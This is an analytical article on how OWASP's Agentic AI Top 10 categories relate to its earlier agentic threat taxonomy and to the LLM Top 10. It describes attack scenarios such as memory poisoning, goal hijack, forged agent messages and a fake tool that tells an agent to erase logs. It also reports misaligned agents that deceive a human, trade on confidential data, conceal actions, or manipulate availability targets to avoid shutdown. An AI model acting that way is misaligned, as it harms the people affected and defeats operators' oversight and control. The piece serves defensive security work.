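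Systems with only one agent, which T5 expressly covered, fit less clearly under ASI08. Its main definition refers to a fault that spreads "across autonomous agents". The sentence quoted by Adversa AI also mentions sessions and workflows, so ASI08 could still cover a single agent that repeats an error from session to session, but this is no longer the typical case. ASI06 is the better match if an attacker planted the falsehood in the agent's memory, but if the agent made it up, a reader has to rely on the broader wording of ASI08.

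Sotiropoulos's slides are not much help with this boundary. Under ASI08, the explanation of how the attack works repeats the ASI06 text about forged content in an agent's memory, probably through a copying error. In the more useful example that follows, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert as authoritative and cause an outage by shutting down services and isolating parts of the network.

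### Permissions and identity

ASI03 combines T3, on badly managed permissions, with T9, on false identities. The two problems are easy to tell apart for human users, where the first might be an employee with access to too many files and the second an intruder with a stolen password.

The difference is less clear with agents, because they often act with credentials received from someone else. Hughes explains that OWASP treats an agent's identity as its persona plus its authentication material, such as access keys, login tokens and sessions delegated by users. Anyone who obtains one of these tokens gets both an identity and its permissions. In the leaked GitHub token example in Sotiropoulos's slides, the weaker agent gains another agent's authority without impersonating anyone.

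The merger also covers problems that share features of both threats. An agent may keep a credential in memory after finishing the task that needed it, giving a later user access intended for someone else. The permission was not removed, as in T3, but the later user is also acting under another person's authority, as in T9. OWASP's recommendations for ASI03, according to Hughes, suit such cases. They include permissions that apply only to one task and expire, separate identities and contexts for each agent, and authorisation of every action.

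These measures are less effective against a convincing impostor, because expiring permissions limit the damage it can do but don't expose it. Under T9, OWASP recommended identity checks and suggested having a second model look for changes in an agent's behaviour that might reveal an impersonator. In one of the T9 scenarios, a rogue agent copies a legitimate agent's interaction style and decisions.

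ASI07 also covers some of T9's subject. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI07 with an attacker who registers a fake agent by copying the description of a real one. Other agents accept the fake as legitimate and send it instructions, which the attacker can read or change. The attacker uses a false identity, but the weakness is that nothing checks who sent or received a message. ASI03 therefore remains the closest successor to T9, which is mainly about gaining unauthorised access under a false identity, and ASI07 covers one way of gaining that access.

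The Top 10 merges access-control violations and identity impersonation, but OWASP's AIVSS project, which develops a method for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities in agents, lists them as separate risks. That makes sense for scoring, since the two may differ in how easily an attacker can exploit them. Listing them separately in the Top 10 would have used two of the ten places for problems that the same team usually has to solve.

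### Messages and the protocols that carry them

T12, Agent Communication Poisoning, is the only ancestor of ASI07. However, ASI07 also covers much of T16, Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse, which appears in version 1.1 of the guide and concerns flaws in protocols such as MCP and A2A.

T12 and T16 describe different ways to make agents act on bad information. In T12, an attacker changes the information itself, for example by sending false messages that make agents seem to agree. In T16, the attacker exploits the rules for exchanging it. In one scenario, a malicious agent in an A2A exchange manipulates the step that should obtain the user's consent. Because the necessary check is missing, an agent approves the deletion of data on its own.

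OWASP defines ASI07 by the missing controls that make both attacks possible. In Hughes's account, these are authentication, integrity and "semantic validation", meaning a check that a message's content makes sense. His examples include intercepting unencrypted messages, altering their contents, and replay attacks, in which someone resends a genuine message, such as an approval, when it no longer applies. This definition is useful in practice because engineers already have solutions for many of these problems. OWASP recommends secure channels, digital signatures, session identifiers with timestamps that expose repeated messages, and a fixed set of accepted protocol versions.

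T12 included a harder problem, which these measures don't solve. A digital signature shows that a particular agent sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message is true. In one of the guide's scenarios, an attacker subtly alters how agents make decisions and creates artificial disagreements until the group becomes unreliable. If the attacker has influenced a legitimate agent, all its messages may carry valid signatures. OWASP's earlier advice to require several agents to agree before a critical decision addressed this problem more directly, although their agreement means little if they all rely on the same false source.

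"Semantic validation" keeps the problem within ASI07's definition, but developers have much less guidance on how to do it. Checking that a payment message contains a number is simple, but checking that the payment is justified may require the receiving agent to repeat the sender's work, which removes much of the benefit of dividing it.

Another reason T16 fits only partly into ASI07 is that some of its attacks come through tools. Two of its three scenarios, a manipulated response from an MCP server and a misleading description of a shared tool, could involve MCP or a tool registry. Neither requires an attacker to interfere with a conversation between two agents. This is consistent with Galileo's report that OWASP cites T16 under ASI02, and with the guide, which places T16 under the question about tools rather than the one about multiple agents.

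### Tired reviewers and deceived users

ASI09 loses the most important distinction by merging T10 (Overwhelming Human-in-the-Loop) with T15 (Human Manipulation). Both threats exploit people, but T15 depends on misplaced trust and T10 mainly on limited attention. A reviewer who has to judge hundreds of requests may distrust the agent and still miss a fraudulent one.

ASI09's definition is closer to T15. It covers adversaries or misaligned designs that exploit human trust to influence decisions or extract information. Hughes observes that, unlike in the other categories, a person takes the final action. OWASP attributes the trust partly to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in a machine, which agents encourage by writing fluently and seeming expert and emotionally perceptive. Hughes's examples include opaque reasoning that leaves users no choice but to trust the result, and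 systems that act as soon as a user agrees, without a final check.

The connection to T10 is that a person approves the agent's actions. In an example by Sotiropoulos, a poisoned memory entry influences a copilot's check of the policy requirements for a supplier payment. The copilot reports that it has verified the requirements and that the payment is safe, and a finance operator approves the fraudulent payment. The victim is a person whose job is to supervise the agent, as in T10, and the method is a believable falsehood, as in T15. Treating the two together draws attention to a weakness that neither threat described fully, which is that human approval fails as a safeguard when the information the person needs comes from the agent under review.

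This applies well to one of T10's scenarios, in which an attacker changes the interface to hide critical information from the reviewer. It applies poorly to the cognitive overload scenario, where the interface may be accurate but the requests are too numerous or urgent. It does not apply to a third scenario, in which the attacker introduces inconsistencies so that people lose trust in the system and no longer know which decisions to believe, because ASI09 is about too much trust.

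The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. According to Hughes, OWASP recommends explicit confirmations for ASI09, along with logs that nobody can alter, detection of unusual behaviour and safeguards in the user interface. Confirmations give a deceived user another chance to notice a mistake but add to the requests an overworked reviewer has to handle. For T10, OWASP had recommended automating low-risk decisions and reserving human attention for unusual, high-risk cases.

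Adversa AI distinguishes three ways cascading failures pass through people: automation bias, where people approve recommendations without checking them; approval fatigue, where they receive too many requests; and trust exploitation, where an agent gives a convincing but false reason. Each needs a different test. An organisation can test for fatigue by measuring how the error rate changes as the number of requests rises, and for trust exploitation by giving reviewers a few persuasive but false requests.

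T10 still counts as merged, since OWASP's short description of ASI09 in Sotiropoulos's slides refers to "unsafe or fraudulent human approvals", the outcome T10 was meant to describe. But it is the weakest fit among the mergers, because someone who reads only the definition of ASI09 could reasonably conclude that a well-informed reviewer is safe, however many decisions she has to make.

### Misbehaviour without an attacker

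T13 covered rogue agents only in multi-agent systems, and ASI10 drops that restriction. The definition in Hughes's account applies to "multi-agent or human-agent ecosystems", so a single agent that works with people can now count as rogue. ASI10 can therefore include at least some of T7, Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors.

Accounts of ASI10 differ on how much of T7 it includes. The formal definition refers to malicious or compromised agents. In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the category as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and do not mention an attacker. Sotiropoulos's slides combine both views, attributing the behaviour to repeated injections, compromised components or gradual drift. Bhavsar and colleagues depart furthest from the formal definition, reserving ASI10 for agents that drift without an attacker driving the change.

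In one of the guide's examples, an agent obtains confidential information about a company's merger plans and uses it to trade illegally. In another, an agent manipulates its own availability targets so that nobody can shut it down. Neither example requires an attacker or a compromised component. Under a strict reading of the formal definition, these agents are not rogue, although they act outside their authorised scope. Under Bhavsar and colleagues' reading, they are typical rogue agents, but an agent that an attacker planted, which was the main concern of T13, is not.

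The broader reading in the slides is the most sensible, because it leaves neither type of case without a category. It also fits what operators can observe, since they often don't know why an agent has started to ignore its limits. The first steps are the same in any case, which are to restrict the agent's access, isolate it and examine the logs. OWASP's recommendations for ASI10, including "trust zones" that separate agents and rapid containment of those that misbehave, are useful whatever the cause.

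Recovery depends on the cause. If an attacker compromised the agent, the operator can revoke its credentials, remove the malicious component and restore a clean version. If the agent broke the rules because doing so helped it meet its target, a clean version may do the same, so the operator has to change the target, the constraints or the model. Under T7, OWASP had recommended training models to refuse harmful tasks and testing whether their stated reasoning agrees with their behaviour. ASI10 gives these measures less prominence and emphasises governance, monitoring and response.

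Another part of T7 falls under ASI09. The agent that lied to a hired worker about a CAPTCHA used his trust to influence his decision. ASI09 covers this because its definition includes "misaligned designs" as well as adversaries. Hughes also mentions agents that invent convincing explanations to hide malicious logic. An agent that conceals its actions from its operator fits ASI10 better, since it isn't persuading the operator to do anything, though the same deception can both conceal and persuade.

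No single category covers T7. The version that involves prompt injection now falls under ASI01, along with T6. T7's central idea, an agent that does harm while pursuing the goal its owner gave it, fits best in ASI10, but only if readers interpret that category more broadly than its formal definition.

### Names that changed

Earlier drafts used different names for two categories, "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01 and "Memory & Context Injection" for ASI06. Both older names remain in circulation because OWASP's own material mixed them with the final ones. In Sotiropoulos's January 2026 slides, an overview lists both older names, while the slides on individual categories use the final names. A chart marked as a release candidate (a near-final draft) combines the final "Agent Goal Hijack" with the older "Memory & Context Injection". The day after the launch, TechIntelPro's *OWASP Top 10 for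 Agentic AI Security Risks Released by Experts* repeated the press release's version, "Agent Behavior Hijacking".

The final names are more precise. "Behavior" could refer to almost anything an agent does, including misusing a tool, while "Goal" identifies what the attacker changes and also appears in the name of T6. "Injection" describes how harmful text enters a system, so it would have made ASI06 hard to distinguish from the prompt injection behind many cases of ASI01. "Poisoning" suggests lasting contamination and returns to the word OWASP used in T1.

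ASI06 changed name but kept its short description. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* uses the release candidate's description under the final name. Readers can therefore treat "Memory & Context Injection" in older documents as the same risk as ASI06, and "Agent Behavior Hijack" as the same risk as ASI01.

### How OWASP updated the guide to match

Version 1.1 of the threats guide, published alongside the list, brought several threats closer to the new categories. It added T16, on communication protocols, which corresponds to ASI07, and T17, on the supply chain, which corresponds to ASI04. It also expanded two of the original threats.

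T9 now includes the theft or misuse of an agent's permanent identity. Some companies register agents in the systems that manage employees' accounts, and OWASP gives Microsoft's Entra Agent ID as an example. In a new scenario, an attacker finds a long-lived access token for such an agent in badly configured cloud storage, uses it to enter several company services, and keeps access until someone revokes or replaces the token.

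In this scenario, the attacker never has to talk to the agent, so filters on its conversations can't stop him. This makes T9 a closer match for ASI03, in which credentials are part of an agent's identity. It also brings T9 closer to T3, because the value of the stolen identity depends on its permissions.

The expanded T13 includes "infectious backdoors", hidden malicious logic that spreads from one agent to another. In OWASP's scenario, several agents help approve transactions in a financial system. One compromised agent includes the harmful logic in its reasoning, other agents use its output, and eventually the whole approval process is compromised. Sotiropoulos's description of ASI10 also includes agents that collude and replicate themselves. The scenario would also fit ASI08, since the damage grows as it spreads. ASI10 better describes the agent that starts the process, and ASI08 better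 describes the other agents' failure to contain it.

OWASP did not rewrite the rest of the guide around the ten categories. T5 is still about hallucinations, although ASI08 covers any spreading fault. T7 still has two conflicting descriptions. T3 and T9 remain separate, as do T10 and T15, each with its own scenarios and defences. The older threats can therefore still help a team that has identified a problem under ASI03 work out whether an agent has too many permissions or someone has stolen its identity. For a problem under ASI09, they can help it work out whether a reviewer believed a false explanation or had no time to read it.

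## Resource overload, repudiation and human attacks on multi-agent systems: threats left without a category

The agentic Top 10 has no category for Resource Overload (T4), Repudiation & Untraceability (T8) or Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems (T14), though parts of each appear in its categories as examples or recommended defences. Someone who reads only the ten category names wouldn't learn that an agent can use up a company's budget, or that nobody may be able to find out afterwards what it did.

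### Resource overload

OWASP's guide gives four scenarios for T4 (resource overload). An attacker can send an AI security system inputs that take so long to analyse that it detects real threats too late. The attacker can also set many agents to work on complex decisions at once, or start tasks that use so much memory that other services fail too. In the fourth scenario, the attacker's requests make an agent call an outside service until the company has used up its quota, which blocks legitimate users and leaves a large bill.

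OWASP expects resource consumption to grow exponentially because agents can start tasks and other agents by themselves. Growth is exponential only if each task starts more than one new task. If every task starts two others, one task leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round, while an agent that repeats one call has made only ten calls by then. A limit on each agent can contain such a loop, but not a growing number of agents that each stay below the limit. OWASP also recommends tracking total consumption to catch agents that overload a system only when combined.

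T4 does not include all the guide's cases of resource exhaustion. The Reflection Loop Trap, in which an agent analyzes itself endlessly, comes under T6. Under T13, several rogue agents flood a system with task requests and delay critical decisions. Under T14, a person sends agents so many high-priority tasks that the security agents among them cannot deal with real threats. All three cause the same kind of overload, but OWASP classified them by how the attacker causes it. OWASP took this approach further by leaving T4 out of the Top 10.

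The closest category to resource overload is now ASI02, Tool Misuse & Exploitation. Galileo links the two through "loop amplification", in which an agent repeats tool calls without limit. Its example is a Taco Bell ordering agent that ordered 18,000 glasses of water in one session. But Galileo also says the agent did what it was told, which suggests a single order for an absurd quantity. That would be closer to a T2 scenario in the guide, where an attacker tricks a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one. Limiting the quantity in each call would prevent both mistakes, but limiting the number of calls would not. Snyk, a security company, gives a clearer example of a loop, in which an agent calls a costly service too often while it plans.

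ASI02 also keeps much of the defence against T4. Galileo reports that OWASP recommends "adaptive tool budgeting", which sets a ceiling on cost, call rate or tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) and automatically throttles an agent that exceeds it. In the guide, OWASP recommended quotas, per-session rate limits and automatic suspension of processes that use too much. Sotiropoulos lists throttles and rate limits among the defences for the whole list, as a way to limit the damage any failing agent can do.

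ASI08, Cascading Failures, covers another kind of loop. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* includes feedback loops, like the one between the pricing and inventory agents. One remedy is a circuit breaker, which cuts the connection between the planning agent and the acting agent when something goes wrong. But repetition alone doesn't place a loop under ASI08. According to Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, the category applies when a defect spreads, and a problem limited to a single compromised agent or input usually belongs elsewhere. PointGuard AI links ASI08 to LLM01, LLM04 and LLM06 in the LLM Top 10, but not to LLM10, Unbounded Consumption. That fits a category about the spread of errors better than one about excessive load.

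The new list doesn't cover all of T4. An attacker who sends inputs that are slow to analyse doesn't make the agent misuse a tool, and the delay need not spread to other agents. The same is true of an agent stuck in self-analysis. These cases still fall under LLM10, which also covers theft of intellectual property, according to SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models*. LLM10 also overlaps with ASI02. Snyk's lesson on LLM10 describes an attacker who exploits a travel-planning bot's recursive behaviour to take it offline and generate a massive bill.

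The case for leaving T4 (Resource Overload) out is fairly strong, because other OWASP lists cover resource exhaustion. The LLM Top 10 remains in force, and Unbounded Consumption moved up in its 2026 edition. OWASP's 2023 API list also has an entry on unrestricted resource consumption. OWASP's AIVSS scoring project has no separate risk for resource exhaustion either. It puts endless tool loops under tool misuse and endless task loops under goal manipulation.

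OWASP argued in the guide that self-starting agents make overload "a more complex and systemic threat", but ASI02 covers only the part that involves tools. A team that follows ASI02 might limit paid tool calls but set no limit on how long the model reasons or how many other agents it starts. The security company Pillar Security has a separate entry in its own classification, *Agent Resource Abuse*, in which an attacker takes over an exposed agent and uses its code sandbox to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Pillar Security maps this entry to ASI02, which is probably the best match available, but the category's definition doesn't convey that the attacker wants free computing power.

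### Repudiation and untraceability

Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. OWASP gives three scenarios for this threat, T8. In one, an attacker manipulates a financial system's records so that unauthorised transactions are missing or incomplete. In another, the attacker gets a security agent to act in ways that leave little or no record. In the third, which involves no attacker, a company in a regulated industry keeps such poor logs that it can't show whether its agent's decisions complied with the rules.

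Both repudiation and denial of service, the usual result of T4, are standard subjects in threat modelling. They are two of the six threat types in STRIDE, a scheme that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its name is an acronym:

- Spoofing: using a false identity
- Tampering: changing data or code without permission
- Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove
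- Information disclosure: revealing data to people who shouldn't see it
- Denial of service: making a system unavailable
- Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one shouldn't have.

A team using STRIDE checks each part of a system for six types of threat. Spoofing and elevation of privilege clearly correspond to ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse, and tampering is central to ASI06 and ASI07, which concern memory and messages. The other three types, information disclosure, repudiation and denial of service, have no direct counterpart in the agentic Top 10. Information disclosure has no category of its own because data theft appears as a result of several others. The gaps also partly reflect OWASP's focus on what is new about agents, since developers have dealt with denial of service and missing logs for decades.

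OWASP treated logging as a defence before it dropped T8 as a threat. Five of the guide's six playbooks (sets of recommended measures) include some kind of logging, such as records of tool calls, memory access or messages between agents. The other playbook, on identity and permissions, assumes that access logs exist, because it recommends comparing login attempts against them. The guide therefore listed T8 as a separate threat even though its remedy, logging, was already part of the defence against most of the others.

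The agentic Top 10 has no category for repudiation but keeps the defence against it, logging, which published accounts of OWASP's recommendations attach to at least three of the ten categories. For ASI02, Galileo calls for immutable logs of all tool calls and parameter changes. For ASI08, PointGuard AI recommends tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered them, so that investigators can trace a failure. Hughes mentions immutable logs among OWASP's recommendations for ASI09, and for ASI10 he mentions monitoring, which requires at least some record of what agents do. Sotiropoulos recommends logging everything "with provenance", including where information came from, for the whole list.

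Cross-references to T8 also vary, which is to be expected because the problem can accompany any attack. Adversa AI reports that OWASP cites T8 under ASI08. The AIVSS project has a core risk called Agent Untraceability, which OWASP lists as a secondary match for ASI03 and ASI10 but not as the primary match for any category. The match with ASI03 makes sense because an agent that uses borrowed credentials can hide who is responsible, and the match with ASI10 makes sense because a rogue agent may evade monitoring. According to the AIVSS document, the agentic Top 10 is largely based on the ten AIVSS core risks. If that is right, the Top 10 team could have used untraceability as a category and decided not to.

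The usual argument for this decision is that a missing log is an effect or a complication, not a cause of harm. A December 2025 survey of AIVSS contributors offers some support. On average, they ranked Agent Untraceability lower than most of the other core risks, and their explanations suggest they saw it as a problem that becomes serious after something else has failed. But they ranked Agent Cascading Failures low for the same reason, and that risk has its own category. The survey is also weak evidence for any precise order, since the average scores for the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the full range.

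A better argument is that a cascade adds new damage, while a missing log mainly hides damage that has already happened. This holds for most incidents but not for OWASP's regulated company, which may be breaking the law simply because it can't account for its agent's decisions.

OWASP could also point to its web Top 10. The guide refers readers to the 2021 edition for general threats, and that edition has a category for logging and monitoring failures, so OWASP has already based a category on a missing control. However, logs designed for ordinary web applications may not be enough for agents. According to OWASP's AIVSS document, an agent may temporarily take on the roles of different users and systems, so records of a single operation may be scattered across several logs under several identities. Without a shared identifier, investigators can't easily put these records together. They may not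 be able to repeat the operation either, because an agent can respond to the same prompt with different actions.

An agent can also destroy the evidence of an attack. In one AIVSS scenario, a compromised MCP server offers a fake tool called SystemMonitor, which steals data and tells the agent to "clean temporary debug logs", an instruction that looks to the agent like routine maintenance. In another, attackers use a departed contractor's old access token to insert a backdoor into a company's software, and the logs show only generic names of automated accounts. The Top 10 covers the fake tool under ASI04 and the old token under ASI03, but neither category's definition covers the company's inability to work out what else the attackers did.

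Omitting T8 is harder to defend than omitting T4. LLM10 covers most of what the agentic Top 10 leaves out about excessive consumption, but no entry in the LLM Top 10 covers missing logs, and the web Top 10 wasn't written with agents in mind.

### Human attacks on multi-agent systems

The four scenarios for T14 in OWASP's guide now belong in different places:

- **Delegation loop.** An attacker passes a request between agents until one grants higher access because it assumes that another has already checked the request. This fits ASI03, whose definition includes the exploitation of delegation.
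- **Impersonation.** An attacker compromises the agents that verify identities and control access, so that one falsely vouches for another. ASI03 covers the unauthorised access, and ASI10 covers the compromised agents. ASI07 also applies if the attacker forges messages between them.
- **Approval forgery.** A fraudster exploits inconsistencies between agents that each perform part of an identity check. Each agent approves him, although he would fail the complete check. ASI03 is the closest match, but the attacker needs no stolen credentials or inherited permissions.
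- **Task saturation.** The flood of urgent tasks fits ASI08 if the overload causes failures elsewhere. Otherwise it has no category, for the same reasons as T4.

The corresponding AIVSS risk, Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation, is just as scattered. OWASP matches it primarily to ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, and secondarily to ASI02, ASI04 and ASI08. It doesn't link the risk to ASI03, although ASI03 fits at least two of the T14 scenarios. The AIVSS risk is broader than T14, which may explain part of the difference. ASI07 covers messages that someone has intercepted, forged or altered, but in a delegation loop, each agent relies on a check that none of them performed, even though every message may be genuine.

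T14 is the most debatable of the three omissions, because ASI03 has arguably absorbed it. Two of T14's scenarios end with unauthorised access, and ASI03's definition includes delegation. But T14 also includes attacks that disrupt work without gaining any access, and the approval forgery depends on how agents combine their decisions. No category focuses on either, so T14 narrowly belongs with the threats left without a category.

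The main argument for leaving out T14, Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems, is that its definition depends on who the attacker is, and a defender gains little from knowing that the attacker is human. An agent that grants access without checking who authorised the request makes the same mistake whether the request came from a person or a rogue agent. The remedies are also similar, since OWASP recommends restricting delegation between agents for T14 and, for T3, Privilege Compromise, preventing agents from delegating privileges to each other unless a predefined workflow allows it. A separate category would therefore have repeated much of ASI03.

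On the other hand, T14 drew attention to failures that are hard to see by examining one agent at a time. In the approval forgery, an auditor who tested each agent separately might find that all of them work as designed. The guide's defences include splitting up tasks so that an attacker can't gain rights by moving from agent to agent, and looking for actions that one agent denied and another later approved, which requires comparing decisions across the whole system. Signed messages, the standard defence for ASI07, would not reveal the problem. Neither would short-lived permissions, part of the defence for ASI03, because nobody has misused a permission when the fraudster receives his approval.

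Contributors to the AIVSS survey ranked multi-agent exploitation in the upper middle, above cascading failures, so the survey doesn't suggest that it matters less than the risks that became categories. However, they mostly described it as increasing the scale of an attack after another control has failed, so they may not have considered it a separate cause either.

### An agent that loops overnight

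A single incident can involve two of these omissions. Suppose a company tells an agent to collect competitors' prices overnight and to continue until its table is complete. One competitor doesn't publish its prices, so the table is never complete. Every ten seconds, the agent spends 25 cents on another search and a model call. After ten hours, it has done this 3,600 times and spent $900.

Resource overload is a realistic threat. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* describes agents that keep calling tools because no result clearly satisfies a vague goal. Each call looks normal, and nothing limits spending, the number of calls or the length of the session. These loops often run for days before someone sees the bill.

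In the morning, the company finds that the agent's software has kept only the last few steps. The search provider's bill lists the requests, but under an account that several agents share. The company therefore has an expensive loop and no usable log of it.

| List | The loop and its cost | The missing log |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10 (2025) | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | No entry |
| Agentic threats guide | T4 Resource Overload, although its definition assumes an attacker | T8 Repudiation & Untraceability |
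| Agentic Top 10 | ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | No category, but logging is a recommended defence under ASI02 |
| AIVSS core risks | Agentic AI Tool Misuse | Agent Untraceability |
| STRIDE | Denial of service, if the loop uses up a quota that others need | Repudiation |

The loop belongs under ASI02 because the agent uses permitted tools in an unintended way. Here the new definition improves on the guide's T4 and T2, which both assume an attacker. ASI08 doesn't apply, since only one agent is involved and the fault hasn't spread. If two agents had kept sending the table back to each other, PolicyLayer would still call it a runaway loop. By Snyk's test, it would become a cascading failure only if the defect spread and caused wider damage, for example if other agents started buying or selling based on the faulty table.

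The missing log also makes the classification uncertain. One of the web pages may have contained hidden instructions telling the agent to check every price again. In that case an attacker changed the agent's task, and the incident belongs under ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) as well as ASI02. The company can't tell whether this happened. A spending limit would have contained the loop either way, but if there was an attacker, the company also needs to know whether the page told the agent to do anything else, such as send data to an outside address. Without logs, a team may not be able to tell which of the ten categories applies, and this is the strongest reason to treat untraceability as more than a missing precaution.

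### When the list becomes a checklist

OWASP presents the agentic Top 10 only as a starting point, but security teams and vendors use its identifiers to label their findings, as Pillar Security does when it maps resource abuse to ASI02. In the example, a team would record the loop under ASI02, together with incidents in which an agent deleted data or sent it to an attacker. It would have no label for the missing log. If the team counted its findings by category, the totals would omit the missing log, and the cost problem would be hard to distinguish from other tool misuse.

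How much this matters depends on which part of the list a team uses. Galileo's checklist for ASI02 includes both spending limits and immutable logs, so a team that followed it could have prevented both problems in the example. A team that only asked whether its agents were exposed to each of the ten named risks might have prevented neither. Even a team that uses the full recommendations can miss the logging advice if it decides that the category containing it doesn't apply to its system.

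OWASP could have made room for untraceability, for example by combining ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution, with ASI02, since the AIVSS project already treats both primarily as tool misuse. But that would have made code execution less prominent, even though the launch post cites a real incident for it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe a focus on real incidents, which also makes missing logs less likely to get a category, because people usually describe an incident by the damage it caused, such as a deleted database, and mention poor records, if at all, as a reason the investigation took so long. But this focus can't fully explain the omission, since four of the chosen categories also lack a cited case.

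## What became of the ten LLM Top 10 entries

The lack of a matching category in the agentic Top 10 matters less for an LLM Top 10 entry than for an agentic threat, because OWASP still maintains the LLM Top 10. The links between these two lists are also easier to establish, since OWASP states them in an appendix to the agentic Top 10, which the security company NeuralTrust reproduces. Each agentic category has between one and four related LLM entries. The entry numbers are those of the 2025 edition, in which LLM06 is Excessive Agency; in the 2026 edition, LLM06 is Unbounded Consumption.

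The appendix contains 23 links to LLM Top 10 entries. Prompt Injection (LLM01) and Excessive Agency (LLM06) have six each, together more than half the total, and every agentic entry except ASI04 (supply chain) and ASI10 (Rogue Agents) cites at least one of them. System Prompt Leakage (LLM07) and Unbounded Consumption (LLM10) have no links, so PointGuard AI's overview of the list overstates the mapping when it describes each category as mapped to LLM01 through LLM10.

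The links in the table come from OWASP's appendix. A link means that OWASP considered an entry relevant to a category, not that the category replaces it. The outcomes are inferred from the definitions, using the same test as for the fifteen threats.

| LLM entry (2025 edition) | Categories that cite it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01, ASI03, ASI05, ASI06, ASI08, ASI09 | Kept, in ASI01 |
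| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | ASI03, ASI07, ASI10 | Left without a category |
| LLM03 Supply Chain | ASI04 | Kept, in ASI04 |
| LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | ASI06, ASI08 | Merged with LLM08, in ASI06 |
| LLM05 Improper Output Handling | ASI05, ASI09 | Kept, in ASI05 |
| LLM06 Excessive Agency | ASI01, ASI02, ASI03, ASI07, ASI08, ASI09 | Divided between ASI02 and ASI03 |
| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | None | Left without a category |
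| LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | ASI06 | Merged with LLM04, in ASI06 |
| LLM09 Misinformation | ASI09, ASI10 | Kept, in ASI09 |
| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | None | Left without a category |

Some of these outcomes are approximate, because several entries cover cases that can happen in any application with a language model, while their agentic successors cover only the cases that matter for agents.

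### The three root causes of Excessive Agency

*The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* (McClellan, 2026) describes an incident that involves all three root causes of Excessive Agency: unnecessary functions, permissions and autonomy. In April 2026, a PocketOS agent permanently deleted a table from a production database. The agent was working on a legitimate task but carried it out in the wrong environment. It could delete data, had write access to the production database, and didn't need anyone's confirmation. Removing any one of these would probably have prevented the loss.

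An auditor using the LLM Top 10 could report all three problems under LLM06. In the agentic Top 10, the incident belongs under ASI02 (Tool Misuse & Exploitation), because the agent used a legitimate tool in a harmful way without exceeding its permissions, but the three root causes fall under different entries.

Unnecessary functions lead to ASI02. Adversa AI's example is a summarising agent with a tool for deleting files. Under ASI02, OWASP's remedy is a least-privilege profile for each tool, which limits what the tool may do, how often it may do it and which outside addresses it may contact. But ASI02 is about what an agent does with a tool, while LLM06 is about the agent having the tool. None of the seven attack patterns that Galileo lists from OWASP's text for ASI02 consists simply of an agent having a tool its task doesn't need. An auditor who finds an unused deletion tool can report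 it under LLM06 without further explanation, but to report it under ASI02 she has to explain how the agent might misuse it.

Unnecessary permissions are harder to assign to a single entry because ASI02 and ASI03 (Identity & Privilege Abuse) both cover them. One of Galileo's examples for ASI02 is a bank's research agent that can query every client's records. An attacker poses as a new relationship manager and asks for the holdings and transactions of all the bank's richest clients, supposedly to build a dashboard. The agent writes the data to a shared table that the attacker can read. Limiting the query tool to one client at a time, and to clients assigned to the person asking, would have prevented this.

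In the typical ASI03 case, permissions pass from one holder to another. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes a manager agent that hands a worker its full access when the worker needs only a small part. It also describes workflows that check authorisation at the start but let the agent act after it has lapsed. The remedy is to check each action against current rights and issue credentials for a single task, rather than to narrow the tool, which wouldn't solve either problem.

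Some cases could fit either ASI02 or ASI03. McClellan describes an agent that summarises internal messages using an access token for the company's entire Google Workspace. After an injected instruction, the agent uses the same token to read documents the user never meant it to reach. McClellan treats this as ASI03, but the token permits the access, and ASI02 covers agents that act within their authorised privileges. The choice depends on whether "authorised" means what the token allows or what its owner intended, and these often differ because somebody issued too broad a token.

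Unnecessary autonomy has no category of its own. OWASP recommends human confirmation of destructive actions under ASI02, and ASI09 (Human-Agent Trust Exploitation) covers confirmations that fail because the person trusts the agent too much, but neither is about agents that never ask. OWASP has instead turned this root cause into a principle for the whole list, called Least Agency. According to NeuralTrust, it applies the older principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs, to autonomy, so that an agent is free to act alone only where its task requires it.

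This choice is reasonable because autonomy makes almost every agentic risk worse, so a separate category for it would overlap with most of the others. But a team that records its findings by category has no obvious label for a missing approval step until the agent does something wrong.

### How outside authors divide Excessive Agency

Authors outside OWASP disagree about where Excessive Agency went, partly because they are answering different questions.

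| Source | Categories connected with Excessive Agency |
|---|---|
| OWASP's appendix | ASI01, ASI02, ASI03, ASI07, ASI08, ASI09 |
| McClellan | ASI01, ASI02, ASI05, ASI10 |
| PointGuard AI | ASI03 as its successor, ASI08 as a related category |
| Adversa AI | ASI02, which includes all three root causes |

McClellan, who writes for the software company Speakeasy, argues that the agentic Top 10 splits LLM06 across four categories and that the split matters because each category needs a different kind of control. OWASP's appendix also links LLM06 to ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) and ASI02. But for ASI05 (Unexpected Code Execution) it cites Prompt Injection and Improper Output Handling, and for ASI10 it cites Sensitive Information Disclosure and Misinformation.

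McClellan's case for ASI10 is nevertheless reasonable. In the threats guide, OWASP linked rogue agents (T13) to Excessive Agency, and it is unclear why the link disappeared when T13 became ASI10. An agent that can act without approval has more opportunity to depart from its purpose unnoticed. His example is less persuasive. An agent finishes a data migration, nobody revokes its credentials, and three weeks later an attacker steals them and enters the database. This fits ASI03 better, because the attacker abused permissions the company had left in place after they were no longer needed, and the agent did nothing wrong.

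The main weakness of McClellan's division is that it omits ASI03. Excessive permissions are one of the three root causes in LLM06, and his own description of ASI03 begins with tokens that grant far more access than the task requires.

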